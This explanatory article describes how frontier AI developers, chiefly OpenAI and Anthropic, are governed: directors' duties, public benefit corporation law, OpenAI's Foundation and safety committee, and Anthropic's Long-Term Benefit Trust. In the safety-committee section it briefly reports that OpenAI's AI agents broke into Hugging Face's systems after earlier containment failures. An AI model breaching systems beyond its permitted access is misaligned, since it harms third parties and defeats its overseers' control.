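# Corporate governance and policy teams at frontier AI developers

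## What does governing a frontier AI company involve?

Corporate governance is the set of rules and bodies that determine who controls a company and who can hold its managers to account. At most companies, it mainly protects investors' money. At frontier AI developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, it also affects public safety, because these companies decide largely for themselves how to test a powerful model and whether to release it. Frontier developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, SpaceX (the owner of xAI) and several companies in China. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a set of slides for a conference in Hamburg, argues that company law already is AI law because the most consequential choices about AI happen inside companies.

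Suppose a developer's tests show that its newly trained model could help an amateur break into a hospital's computers. A competitor is about to release a similar model. Should the developer release its model anyway?

The researchers who test a model know its dangers best, but often they can only advise. According to *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, the plaintiffs in Raine v. OpenAI, a lawsuit over the model GPT-4o, accuse OpenAI of overriding its safety team's request for more testing time in order to launch before a competitor. The chief executive usually decides whether to release a model or wait. The board of directors can overrule or replace the chief executive, and at some companies a foundation, a trust, or a founder with most of the votes can replace directors. Investors rarely vote on a particular model, but they can withhold the large sums that developers need. Anthropic has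 committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Regulators can intervene where a statute gives them the power. Courts mostly become involved after somebody claims harm, though not always. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, mentions a suit in which a coalition of advocacy groups accuses Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm.

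On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not give in to business pressure. Hindustan Times reported the promise in *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Whether anyone could hold Amodei to it depends partly on company law, beginning with the rules that govern the board.

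### What directors owe, and to whom

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so Delaware law sets their directors' duties wherever their offices are. Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter puts a company's business under the management or direction of its board. In practice, a board leaves daily work to executives, but it hires and fires them, oversees long-term plans and approves the largest transactions.

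Some of a start-up's directors usually represent investors. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that venture capital firms ask for board seats as one way to limit their risk, and that they buy preferred shares, which carry privileges that common shares lack. Together, these firms often hold most of the votes. A typical start-up board deciding whether to release the dangerous model would therefore include people whose funds invested to make a return.

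Directors have fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. At a charity, directors owe these duties to its purpose. *The Delaware Way*, the state's own guide to fiduciary duties, describes care as making informed decisions and critically reviewing the information management provides. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the company's benefit and setting personal interests aside. The directors owe no fiduciary duty to the hospital in the example, because it is neither the company nor a shareholder.

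Directors of an ordinary company have limited freedom to act for the benefit of anyone but its shareholders. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, an opinion of Delaware's Court of Chancery, Cook (2026) restates the rule that directors must try to maximise the company's long-term value for its shareholders, and may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end. A director may therefore vote to hold back a model because its use in an attack on a hospital would bring lawsuits and ruin the company's reputation, but not for the patients' sake if shareholders would end up poorer.

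Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors without a conflict of interest decided properly if they took due care and acted in good faith, even if the decision turns out badly. A court would therefore be unlikely to fault a board that withheld a dangerous model and cited the risk of liability. The duty of loyalty also favours caution in one respect, because directors may not break the law for profit and must make a good-faith effort to see that the company has compliance policies and that senior managers follow them.

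Delaware courts expect boards to monitor "mission-critical" risks in particular. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* contends that harm to users is becoming such a risk for AI companies, and cites a Los Angeles jury that found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design in March 2026. The awards were tiny for companies of that size, $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against YouTube. The argument is much stronger now that Meta has agreed, in August, to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. But it applies only to harms that cost the company money, and a developer might never pay for much of the damage its model does to strangers.

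A board's duty to shareholders constrains it most when someone offers to buy the company. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis on Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Gadinis argues that the price was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to run a public forum. The directors of an ordinary AI company would face the same problem if a careless buyer made the best offer. At other times, the pressure on a board comes mostly from shareholders' power to replace directors they consider too cautious.

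### What a public benefit corporation changes

Since 2013 Delaware has offered another form, the public benefit corporation (PBC). It is a for-profit company with a stated public benefit in its charter, the founding document that sets its purpose and its shareholders' rights. Anthropic is a PBC, and so is OpenAI's business, OpenAI Group. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in the charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

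The statute doesn't specify how to weigh the three. A PBC's board could withhold the dangerous model and say openly that it did so for the hospital's sake, without claiming the decision was good for business. It could also release the model and explain that the revenue, or the good the model would do elsewhere, outweighed the danger.

Vice Chancellor Cook's opinion of July 2026 is the first to work out what this means when control of a PBC changes hands. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, needed cash quickly. Two of its lenders offered $20 million on terms that would let them convert the debt they held into shares, raising their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. The conversion price was $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in the last funding round, in 2021. Holders of more than half the stock objected and asked for a vote. A committee of three independent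 directors approved the deal without one, and some of the shareholders sued. Cook held that the usual duty to get the best price in a sale of control does not bind a PBC's directors, because it would contradict the balancing that section 365 requires. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Confirms* notes that the ruling left open whether courts should still check that the balancing was reasonable. The ruling implies that the board of an AI developer organized as a PBC may turn down the highest bidder.

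Under section 366 of Delaware's corporation law, a public benefit corporation (PBC) must give its shareholders a statement at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The board chooses the objectives, picks the standards for measuring them and assesses its own company's success. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, describes the PBC report as annual and public, but the Delaware Code requires neither. A company's charter or bylaws may require annual or public reports, or outside certification.

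Section 367 limits who can sue to enforce the balance. In an ordinary company, according to Open Casebook, a shareholder needs no minimum holding to sue on the company's behalf. In a PBC, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At the offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, so 2% was worth about $22 billion. Now that its shares trade on Nasdaq, plaintiffs need only $2 million worth, or about 24,000 shares at that price, which a small fund could hold. OpenAI is not listed, and at the valuation of over $500 billion that Ebrahim gives for early 2026, its threshold was above $10 billion.

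Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit, so neither the hospital nor its patients could use the balancing duty against the board. They could still sue the company under other law for the harm itself. Only shareholders can privately enforce the balancing duty, and most of them bought their shares to make money. The MPower plaintiffs, for example, complained about dilution and price and did not allege that the committee had neglected the students.

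Shareholders who sued over the mission would then face the statute's safe harbour, which protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed and disinterested and the decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The MPower plaintiffs held nearly 30% of the common stock and still lost before the evidence-gathering stage. They had conceded that the committee was independent, and they offered no facts showing that it had failed to inform itself about all three interests. When they argued that no balancing had taken place, Cook answered that they had to plead facts to support this and could have asked for the company's records first. Damages are even harder to win. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance by directors without a conflict of interest does not count as bad faith or disloyalty, and Delaware lets companies exempt directors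 from damages for lesser breaches.

There is also very little experience with PBCs. The law firm Weil counted nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that were publicly traded or planned to be, and called the case law on their directors' duties scarce. The listed PBCs that Ortutay names, including the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told Ortutay that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. On the evidence so far, PBC law protects directors who want to be careful but does little to compel others to be, so the choice of directors matters more than the wording of their duties.

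### Deciding who the directors are

Several legal tools can prevent ordinary investors from making that choice. Some create a mission guardian, a person or body that can put a company's social purpose ahead of its investors' wishes.

One such tool is a nonprofit parent, a charity that owns or controls the business and appoints its board. The charity's own directors cannot take a share of the profits. The Philadelphia Inquirer, for example, is a PBC owned by a nonprofit, the Lenfest Institute. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, although it owned only about 26% of the stock after the restructuring of October 2025. Its right to appoint directors does not shrink with its share of the profits, so Ebrahim seems to conflate the two in concluding from that percentage that the Foundation has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control.

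A purpose trust serves an aim, whereas an ordinary trust holds property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. This raises the problem of who will complain if the trustees of a purpose trust do nothing. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's directors, is a purpose trust. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the design as the company's outside lawyers, explain it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust agreement allows enforcement by Anthropic itself and by groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. It does not list members of the public, who also lack the power to enforce a company's duties under PBC law.

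Companies can also divide their stock into classes with different voting and economic rights. Founders of technology companies often keep shares with many votes each and sell shares with one vote or none to the public. Anthropic has separated voting power from economic rights further than most. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes its five classes, one of which is a single share that gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits. Share classes can protect a mission or simply keep a founder in charge, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which purpose they serve.

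If one holder can elect most of a listed company's directors, the company counts as a controlled company, and the exchange excuses it from some rules on independent directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on the committee that handles board nominations. Exchanges write the independence rules to protect outside shareholders from insiders, so a structure meant to shield the mission from investors also removes some checks on management.

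Most of these tools affect a release decision only indirectly. Anthropic's Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive or block a model. It can replace directors, who can do both, but that takes time and requires the trustees to know that something is wrong. Formal power can also fail when a board uses it. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Fan and Nguyen recount that within five days Altman was back and most of the directors were gone.

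### Rules and the staff who apply them

A board also needs a standard for how much danger is too much. Developers set one in safety frameworks, their own published rules for testing models for severe risks and for what must happen when a model reaches a risk threshold. Microsoft's framework, for example, grew out of commitments the company made at a summit in Seoul in 2024 and tracks dangerous capabilities in its most advanced models. As of July 2026, xAI had only a draft, according to *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*. With a framework in place, the argument over the hospital model starts from a limit the company set before a competitor's launch was a week away. The company can usually change that limit, however, so it matters who has to approve the change.

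Three groups of staff support these decisions, and outsiders often confuse them. The policy team deals with governments and develops the company's positions on law and public questions. The legal team handles disputes and contracts. Governance and compliance staff maintain the internal rules and collect evidence that people follow them. Some companies also have an internal audit team, independent of management, that checks whether the controls work and reports to the board.

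One case involves all three kinds of work. In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged a user's account for planning gun violence. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* recounts that a safety team urged the company to notify the authorities, but its leaders only closed the account because the case did not meet an internal threshold of "credible and imminent" danger. The user carried out the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. Setting such a threshold and recording how staff applied it is governance and compliance work. The legal team handles the seven lawsuits that followed. Canada has since introduced an online harms bill and is considering whether to require companies to report threats, and the policy team handles the company's response.

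Governing an AI company can take a large staff. By early 2025, more than 400 people at Microsoft worked on responsible AI, and its reviewers had received over 900 submissions about sensitive uses. A company council meets quarterly and reports to a board committee through the chief executive. A researcher's worrying finding can reach the board this way, but it passes through the chief executive, who is most likely to want the release to go ahead.

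The table compares the main developers as of December 2026. Alibaba and DeepSeek represent the Chinese companies. "Ordinary company" means one whose legal form carries no public benefit duty. xAI began as a Nevada public benefit corporation in 2023 and gave up that status after about a year.

| Developer | Legal form | Controlling party | Listing status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit parent | OpenAI Foundation | Unlisted; listing expected in 2027 |
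| Anthropic | PBC | Long-Term Benefit Trust for most board seats; seven co-founders for most other votes | Nasdaq, since November 2026 |
| Google (Alphabet) | Ordinary company | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through high-vote shares | Listed since 2004 |
| Meta | Ordinary company | Founder Mark Zuckerberg, through high-vote shares | Listed since 2012 |
| Microsoft | Ordinary company | No single holder | Listed since 1986 |
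| Amazon | Ordinary company | No single holder | Listed since 1997 |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Ordinary company | Elon Musk | Listed since June 2026 |
| Alibaba | Ordinary company (Cayman Islands) | A partnership of senior managers, which can nominate most directors | New York and Hong Kong |
| DeepSeek | Private Chinese company | Founder Liang Wenfeng | Unlisted |

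## How does a nonprofit control OpenAI?

The OpenAI Foundation is older than the business whose directors it appoints, and set that business up to pay for its research.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit lab with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In 2019, the nonprofit needed far more money for computing, so it created a subsidiary that could take investment. According to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*, Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and over $13 billion by 2024, in return for a share of profits capped at 100 times its initial investment. Profits above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

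Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board. The board decided when OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI technology. In principle, OpenAI could have built AGI and the board could have declined to sell it.

### Why the 2023 board could not make its decision hold

By November 2023 the board had six members. *Non-profit motives*, a magazine article from that month, lists three co-founders (Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever) and three outsiders (Quora co-founder Adam D'Angelo, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner of Georgetown University). Under the bylaws, a majority of directors could add or remove board members, and the board answered to nobody else.

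On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders used that majority to dismiss Altman as chief executive and remove Brockman as chair, a decision on which investors had no vote. The only reason the four directors gave was that Altman had not been consistently candid with the board.

The board's decision to dismiss Altman lasted five days. The board controlled the company, but the company's value lay in several hundred researchers and engineers, who could resign, and in computing power, which Microsoft supplied. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. Even Sutskever signed the staff's letter threatening to take those jobs unless the directors stepped down. Many employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal endangered a planned sale of their shares.

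Even a director who cared only about the mission had reason to give in. If the staff had left for Microsoft, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with few people to run it, and the researchers would have built the same systems at a company where no charity had any say. Altman returned. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo was still on the board by June 2026, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026).

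The Foundation's most specific power today is to hold back a model, and it kept that power largely because of two state officials. Employees have much less reason to walk out over a model that the board delays for a few weeks than over the removal of a popular chief executive.

### How two attorneys general kept the nonprofit in charge

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control. The business would become a public benefit corporation and run itself, while the nonprofit would make grants for health care, education and science. Investors had a strong interest in the change because the $6.6 billion they had just invested would turn into debt if OpenAI did not convert.

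A charity has no shareholders to object if its directors sell its assets too cheaply or abandon its purpose, so state attorneys general have that job. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state. Engadget's *Labor and nonprofit coalition calls on California AG to stop OpenAI* reports that unions and nonprofit groups petitioned California to stop the conversion. Delaware hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to examine the deal.

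In May 2025 OpenAI reversed course and said the nonprofit would keep control. Ordinary stock would replace the capped profits. OpenAI said caps had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many AGI companies. The Delaware Department of Justice says the two attorneys general prompted the reversal.

The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the stakes at closing as 26% for the Foundation, roughly 27% for Microsoft, and 47% for other investors and current and former employees. The nonprofit lost its claim to profits above the caps and much of its say over AGI. An independent panel must now verify any declaration that OpenAI has reached AGI, and Microsoft keeps some commercial rights to later products through 2032, according to Castanet's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.

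*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group of advocates who had opposed the conversion, calls the result a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan. But the nonprofit has less control than it had before the restructuring. It used to manage the business directly, whereas the Foundation now appoints the people who manage it and has a direct say only on safety and security.

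### What OpenAI promised the states

The most detailed text on the nonprofit's control of OpenAI is a memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General's Office (2025). Delaware issued a statement that it did not object to the deal, on the condition that OpenAI keep a nearly identical list of commitments.

The Foundation's control depends on a special class of OpenAI shares, called Class N. As long as the Foundation holds these shares, only its board can appoint directors of the business, OpenAI Group. The board can also remove directors, as can investors, but investors cannot choose the replacements. According to Not For Private Gain, removal by investors takes a two-thirds shareholder vote, and they can remove at most a third of the directors in any twelve months. If votes had matched the ownership split at closing, the Foundation's 26% would not have been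 enough to block such a vote, but investors would have needed nearly all the other votes, including Microsoft's.

OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval for six kinds of action:

- changing its corporate governance guidelines
- changing the part of its charter that states the mission
- selling the company or its material assets
- issuing more Class N stock
- creating other stock that can vote on directors, with an exception for some Class B shares
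- amending its charter or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N holder for harm

These approvals protect the Foundation from the company, but none of them prevents the Foundation from giving up its own Class N shares. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board decides when, "if ever", to do so.

Directors of a PBC normally balance stockholders' financial interests against other interests. On safety and security questions, however, OpenAI's charter requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest", so they can't justify a reckless launch by citing stockholders' returns.

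The rule still leaves plenty of room for argument. The mission is to make AGI benefit humanity, so a director could vote to release a dangerous model on the grounds that it would help more people than it harmed, or that a careless competitor would otherwise take the lead. Directors could also consider profit as a way to fund the mission. The rule applies only to "safety and security issues", and OpenAI has not published how it interprets that phrase. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not clearly covering lobbying, where commercial interests and the mission may also conflict.

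OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, according to Mint's article. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics one year after the agreements, describes this as removing safety from the mission. But the change probably has little legal effect, because the memorandum defines the mission as the wording in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and the Delaware Department of Justice describes that mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI.

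California can also enforce these promises from outside the company by taking a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the business, a material cut in Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. A notice that omits material facts does not count. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the proposal, but has no veto under the memorandum and would have to go to court to stop it.

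Because the attorneys general supervise charities, they can also act against the Foundation's directors for failing in their duties. Not For Private Gain argues that these failures would include allowing a dangerous release for commercial reasons. No attorney general has yet tested that argument against OpenAI in court.

### How the safety committee could stop a release

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has the power to stop a model's release. OpenAI created it in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of its first members (OpenAI, 2024). Altman left that September, when the board gave the committee wider authority. Its chair is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members include D'Angelo and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who ran the National Security Agency.

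Suppose the model in the earlier hospital example were OpenAI's. The table follows the steps from discovery to refusal.

| Step | Basis for the SSC's power | What the public can read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning of the danger | Its chair may attend all OpenAI Group board meetings and receives the safety information given to that board | The full commitment |
| Reviewing the model | A resolution of the nonprofit's board, dated 15 September 2024 | One quoted passage; the resolution itself is unpublished |
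| Requiring fixes or a halt | Authority to do so even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow release | The full commitment |
| Binding the business | A contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group | That OpenAI promised one; the text is unpublished |
| Responding to a refusal | The Foundation can replace OpenAI Group's directors, and California can sue | Both powers, but not any remedies in the contract |

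The contract matters because the SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board and cannot simply give orders to engineers at OpenAI Group, the separate corporation that owns the model. The memorandum therefore required the Foundation and OpenAI Group to sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right", in line with practice before the restructuring. OpenAI had to send the contract to California's attorney general, so the state should know what counts as a safety decision and what happens if the company ignores one.

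The first step looks weaker to me than the third, since a committee can halt only what it knows about.

The chair's right covers what reaches OpenAI Group's board, but researchers' worries may never reach it. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, after earlier failures to contain them. Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's compliance that September and found no public information on whether anyone had told the SSC about those earlier failures. OpenAI has since said the committee will oversee its investigation.

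### Two formal delays

The best evidence that the SSC uses its power comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, sued the company and Altman over its turn from charity to business. Kolter testified at the trial in May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". At other times, he said, its requests for more data had held up a release without any formal step. He also said the company had not pushed back.

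This is sworn testimony from the person best placed to know, and it shows that the committee does more than sign off on launches. But nobody has published which models it delayed, for how long or why. Kolter's description would fit either a two-day wait for a missing test result or a two-month halt over a serious danger. Because the company accepted each delay, the delays don't show whether the SSC could stop a launch that Altman was determined to make.

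The trial ended in OpenAI's favour when the jury returned a verdict against Musk. But the state agreements do not depend on Musk's claims, and the verdict is not evidence of how well or how poorly the SSC does its work.

### Nearly the same people on both boards

The Foundation's board has 11 members, and nine of them also sit on the board of OpenAI Group. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, chairs both. Most of the Foundation's board members are therefore judging themselves when they consider whether to dismiss the company's directors. Not For Private Gain warns that the power to hire and fire directors will mean almost nothing if these shared members end up loyal mainly to the business.

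OpenAI presents the overlap as deliberate. It says shared directors avoid "fragmented governance" and help the mission and commercial success advance together. The argument has some merit. The 2023 board knew its legal powers better than it knew the company's staff, and a Foundation board with no ties to the business might repeat its mistake. The agreements call for directors who hold both seats to attend yearly training on the duties of each, which seems a modest remedy for a conflict built into the structure.

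The states also gave the OpenAI Foundation a year to add a second director, besides Kolter, who would serve only on the Foundation's board. It appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He joined the SSC and may observe OpenAI Group's board meetings but not vote. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment satisfied the memorandum, but calls it the bare minimum.

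California's text refers to a "current" director serving only on the Foundation's board, and OpenAI had said that an existing director would leave the company's board to do this. OpenAI instead added a new director, so nobody gave up a seat on the company's board. Delaware's wording requires only that two Foundation directors not sit on the company's board. The SSC probably gained more from adding a specialist in AI risk than it would have from having one fewer director who sits on both boards.

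Christiano is also unusually blunt for a company's overseer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) gives a subjective estimate of the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI: 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. Christiano writes that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that joining the board does not endorse OpenAI's safety practices. Christiano still advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but will stay out of the center's work on OpenAI and on all model evaluations.

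Some other directors have business interests that could bias their judgment. *OpenAI Report Card* lists several, drawing partly on documents from the Musk trial. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo hold shares. Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company that has been negotiating to sell power to OpenAI. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI start-up that is a business partner of OpenAI. According to Not For Private Gain, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that OpenAI features as customers.

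None of this proves that OpenAI overpaid or that a director voted for personal gain. D'Angelo's position is the most awkward because he sits on the SSC, and a supplier with a contract that large does better when OpenAI grows quickly. The memorandum requires most of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent but lets the board decide which relationships would compromise a director's judgment. OpenAI counts every member of its pre-July board except Altman as independent.

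### A rich foundation with few staff

The Foundation is, on paper, among the wealthiest charities in the world. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued its stake in OpenAI Group at about $130 billion, and by September 2026 Not For Private Gain put it at close to $200 billion. The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

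Almost all of this wealth is in the company the Foundation supervises. If a long safety delay cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the Foundation would lose about $20 billion that it could have spent on curing diseases. A conscientious director could see that as harming the charity's beneficiaries, although the mission-only rule is supposed to keep shareholders' financial interests out of OpenAI Group's safety decisions. The warrant adds to the pressure because it rewards very fast growth, and Not For Private Gain warns that it could bias the SSC towards releasing models.

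*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and argues that they end up resolving tensions in favour of financial interest, whatever their legal structure. OpenAI's history since 2019 mostly fits this argument. The company removed its profit caps and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI, both while it was seeking more capital. The two delays are the main public evidence against this view, but it is hard to give them much weight without knowing what OpenAI gave up by delaying.

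The Foundation has spent little of its wealth so far. It has promised $25 billion for health and for technical work on what it calls AI resilience, without a timetable. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, or about 0.5% of its stake's value at the September valuation. By June its fund for community groups had announced $50 million in grants. Its wealth is in shares of an unlisted company, which are hard to sell quickly, so some slowness is understandable.

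Critics are more concerned about who supervises the company. Inside Philanthropy reported that, as of June 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had a finance chief, an operations director and heads for its grant programmes, but no executive director. In August the Foundation described its team as "still small" and advertised more than 20 jobs. The jobs it named included head of Alzheimer's research and head of grant operations, but none for monitoring the company. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of staff assigned to that work, which leaves the SSC's part-time members dependent on OpenAI Group for help and information.

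Taylor's testimony at the Musk trial also suggests that he sees the Foundation, which he chairs, mainly as a charity that gives money away. Asked about safety researchers at the nonprofit, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and described OpenAI Group as the part that "ensures safety". The question was about research, so his answer does not show that the Foundation has given up oversight.

The Foundation could change this without asking investors for anything. Under the memorandum, OpenAI Group must supply the staff, technology and other resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. A few full-time investigators reporting to Kolter would cost very little for a company of OpenAI's size. Whether the SSC already has such help is unknown, because the services agreement is also unpublished.

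### The annual report

In its September review, Not For Private Gain checked 20 commitments. It rated OpenAI compliant on five, including the SSC's power to halt releases, and presumed compliance on eight more because it found no sign of a breach. It marked three as potential breaches: the mission-only rule, the resources for the nonprofit and the independence of directors. The remaining four were incomplete, uncertain or not yet due. The reviewers are campaigners with a clear position, but they were careful not to claim they had proven a breach. Their main complaint is that outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI is keeping its commitments.

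The memorandum requires OpenAI Group to publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates its progress towards the mission, which goes further than Delaware's law on PBCs. OpenAI had not published one by September 2026, and Not For Private Gain expected the first around late October, the anniversary of the restructuring. None appears to have been published by early December. The memorandum sets no calendar date, so the company might argue that it still has until the end of the year.

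The reviewers want the report to explain when the SSC has delayed a model, how OpenAI keeps the SSC informed of safety incidents, and whether the SSC's rights would survive a stock market listing. They also ask for the contract language that defines a safety and security decision. OpenAI could release that language immediately, since the only parties to the contract are its nonprofit and its business.

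## Who controls Anthropic?

Two groups control Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of its seven directors. The seven co-founders control most other shareholder votes, including the election of the other three directors, through one special share. Public investors get part of the profits but have almost no say in how the company is run.

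The OpenAI Foundation has stronger formal powers than the Trust, which appoints only a bare majority of directors and cannot itself halt a release. But the Trust is more independent of the company it oversees, because none of its trustees is a director of Anthropic and the Trust earns no money from its Anthropic share.

### How the Trust got its majority

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and started their own company the next year. Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who helped design the Trust, set out the founders' reasoning in 2023. The founders thought AI might soon become immensely powerful, and that laws did not yet restrain its developers as they restrain the makers of other powerful technologies. They also believed Anthropic could lead on safety only if it succeeded commercially. They therefore wanted to commit the company to its mission while offering investors a profit.

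The Trust began in 2023 with the right to elect one of five directors. The number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. The right to elect a third was due in May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic had raised over $13 billion by November 2024, so the Trust could have had the right to elect a majority by the middle of 2025.

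The Trust's appointees did not become a majority of the board, which by then had seven seats, until 14 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Kingston, a professor of business ethics who reviewed the Trust's record in 2026, noted that Jay Kreps, another of its appointees, resigned on 22 May. His resignation ended the majority, leaving three directors from the Trust and three from the stockholders.

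The seat was still empty on 7 October, when loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, described who had elected whom. The author, who writes under a pseudonym on the forum LessWrong, worked mainly from the company's charter:

| Who elected them | Directors in early October 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| The Trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one vacancy |
| Common shareholders | Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei |
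| Investors with preferred shares | Yasmin Razavi |

For more than four months, the Trust was entitled to a majority of the board but had only three of the six directors. Under the charter at that time, the chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote if the Trust's directors had disagreed with the other three, barring a conflict of interest.

Outsiders have had trouble working out which directors the Trust chose. Anthropic's announcement of Liddell's appointment did not mention the Trust, and loops inferred by elimination that the Trust had made the appointment. Kingston thought it more likely that Anthropic had counted Daniela Amodei, its president, towards the April majority. The charter supports loops's reading, but Anthropic, which presents the Trust as a safeguard, could have published a list of the directors the Trust chose.

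### What the trustees can do

Anthropic chose the first trustees. Since then, the serving trustees have chosen new ones for one-year terms, after consulting the company's directors and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. This gives Amodei input on who supervises the board he reports to, but the trustees do not need the company's consent.

The trustees' main power is to elect and remove the Class T directors, who fill the Trust's seats on the board. They cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves. They would have to persuade these directors to do it or replace them with others who would. The directors also owe their fiduciary duties to the company, so they are not supposed to vote simply as the trustees tell them.

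The trustees appear to have no veto, though some press accounts make the Trust sound stronger. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as able to block major decisions. Libnanews, which read the final prospectus, describes its role as appointing directors and giving advice. Both accounts can be right if "block" means that directors appointed by the Trust can vote a proposal down.

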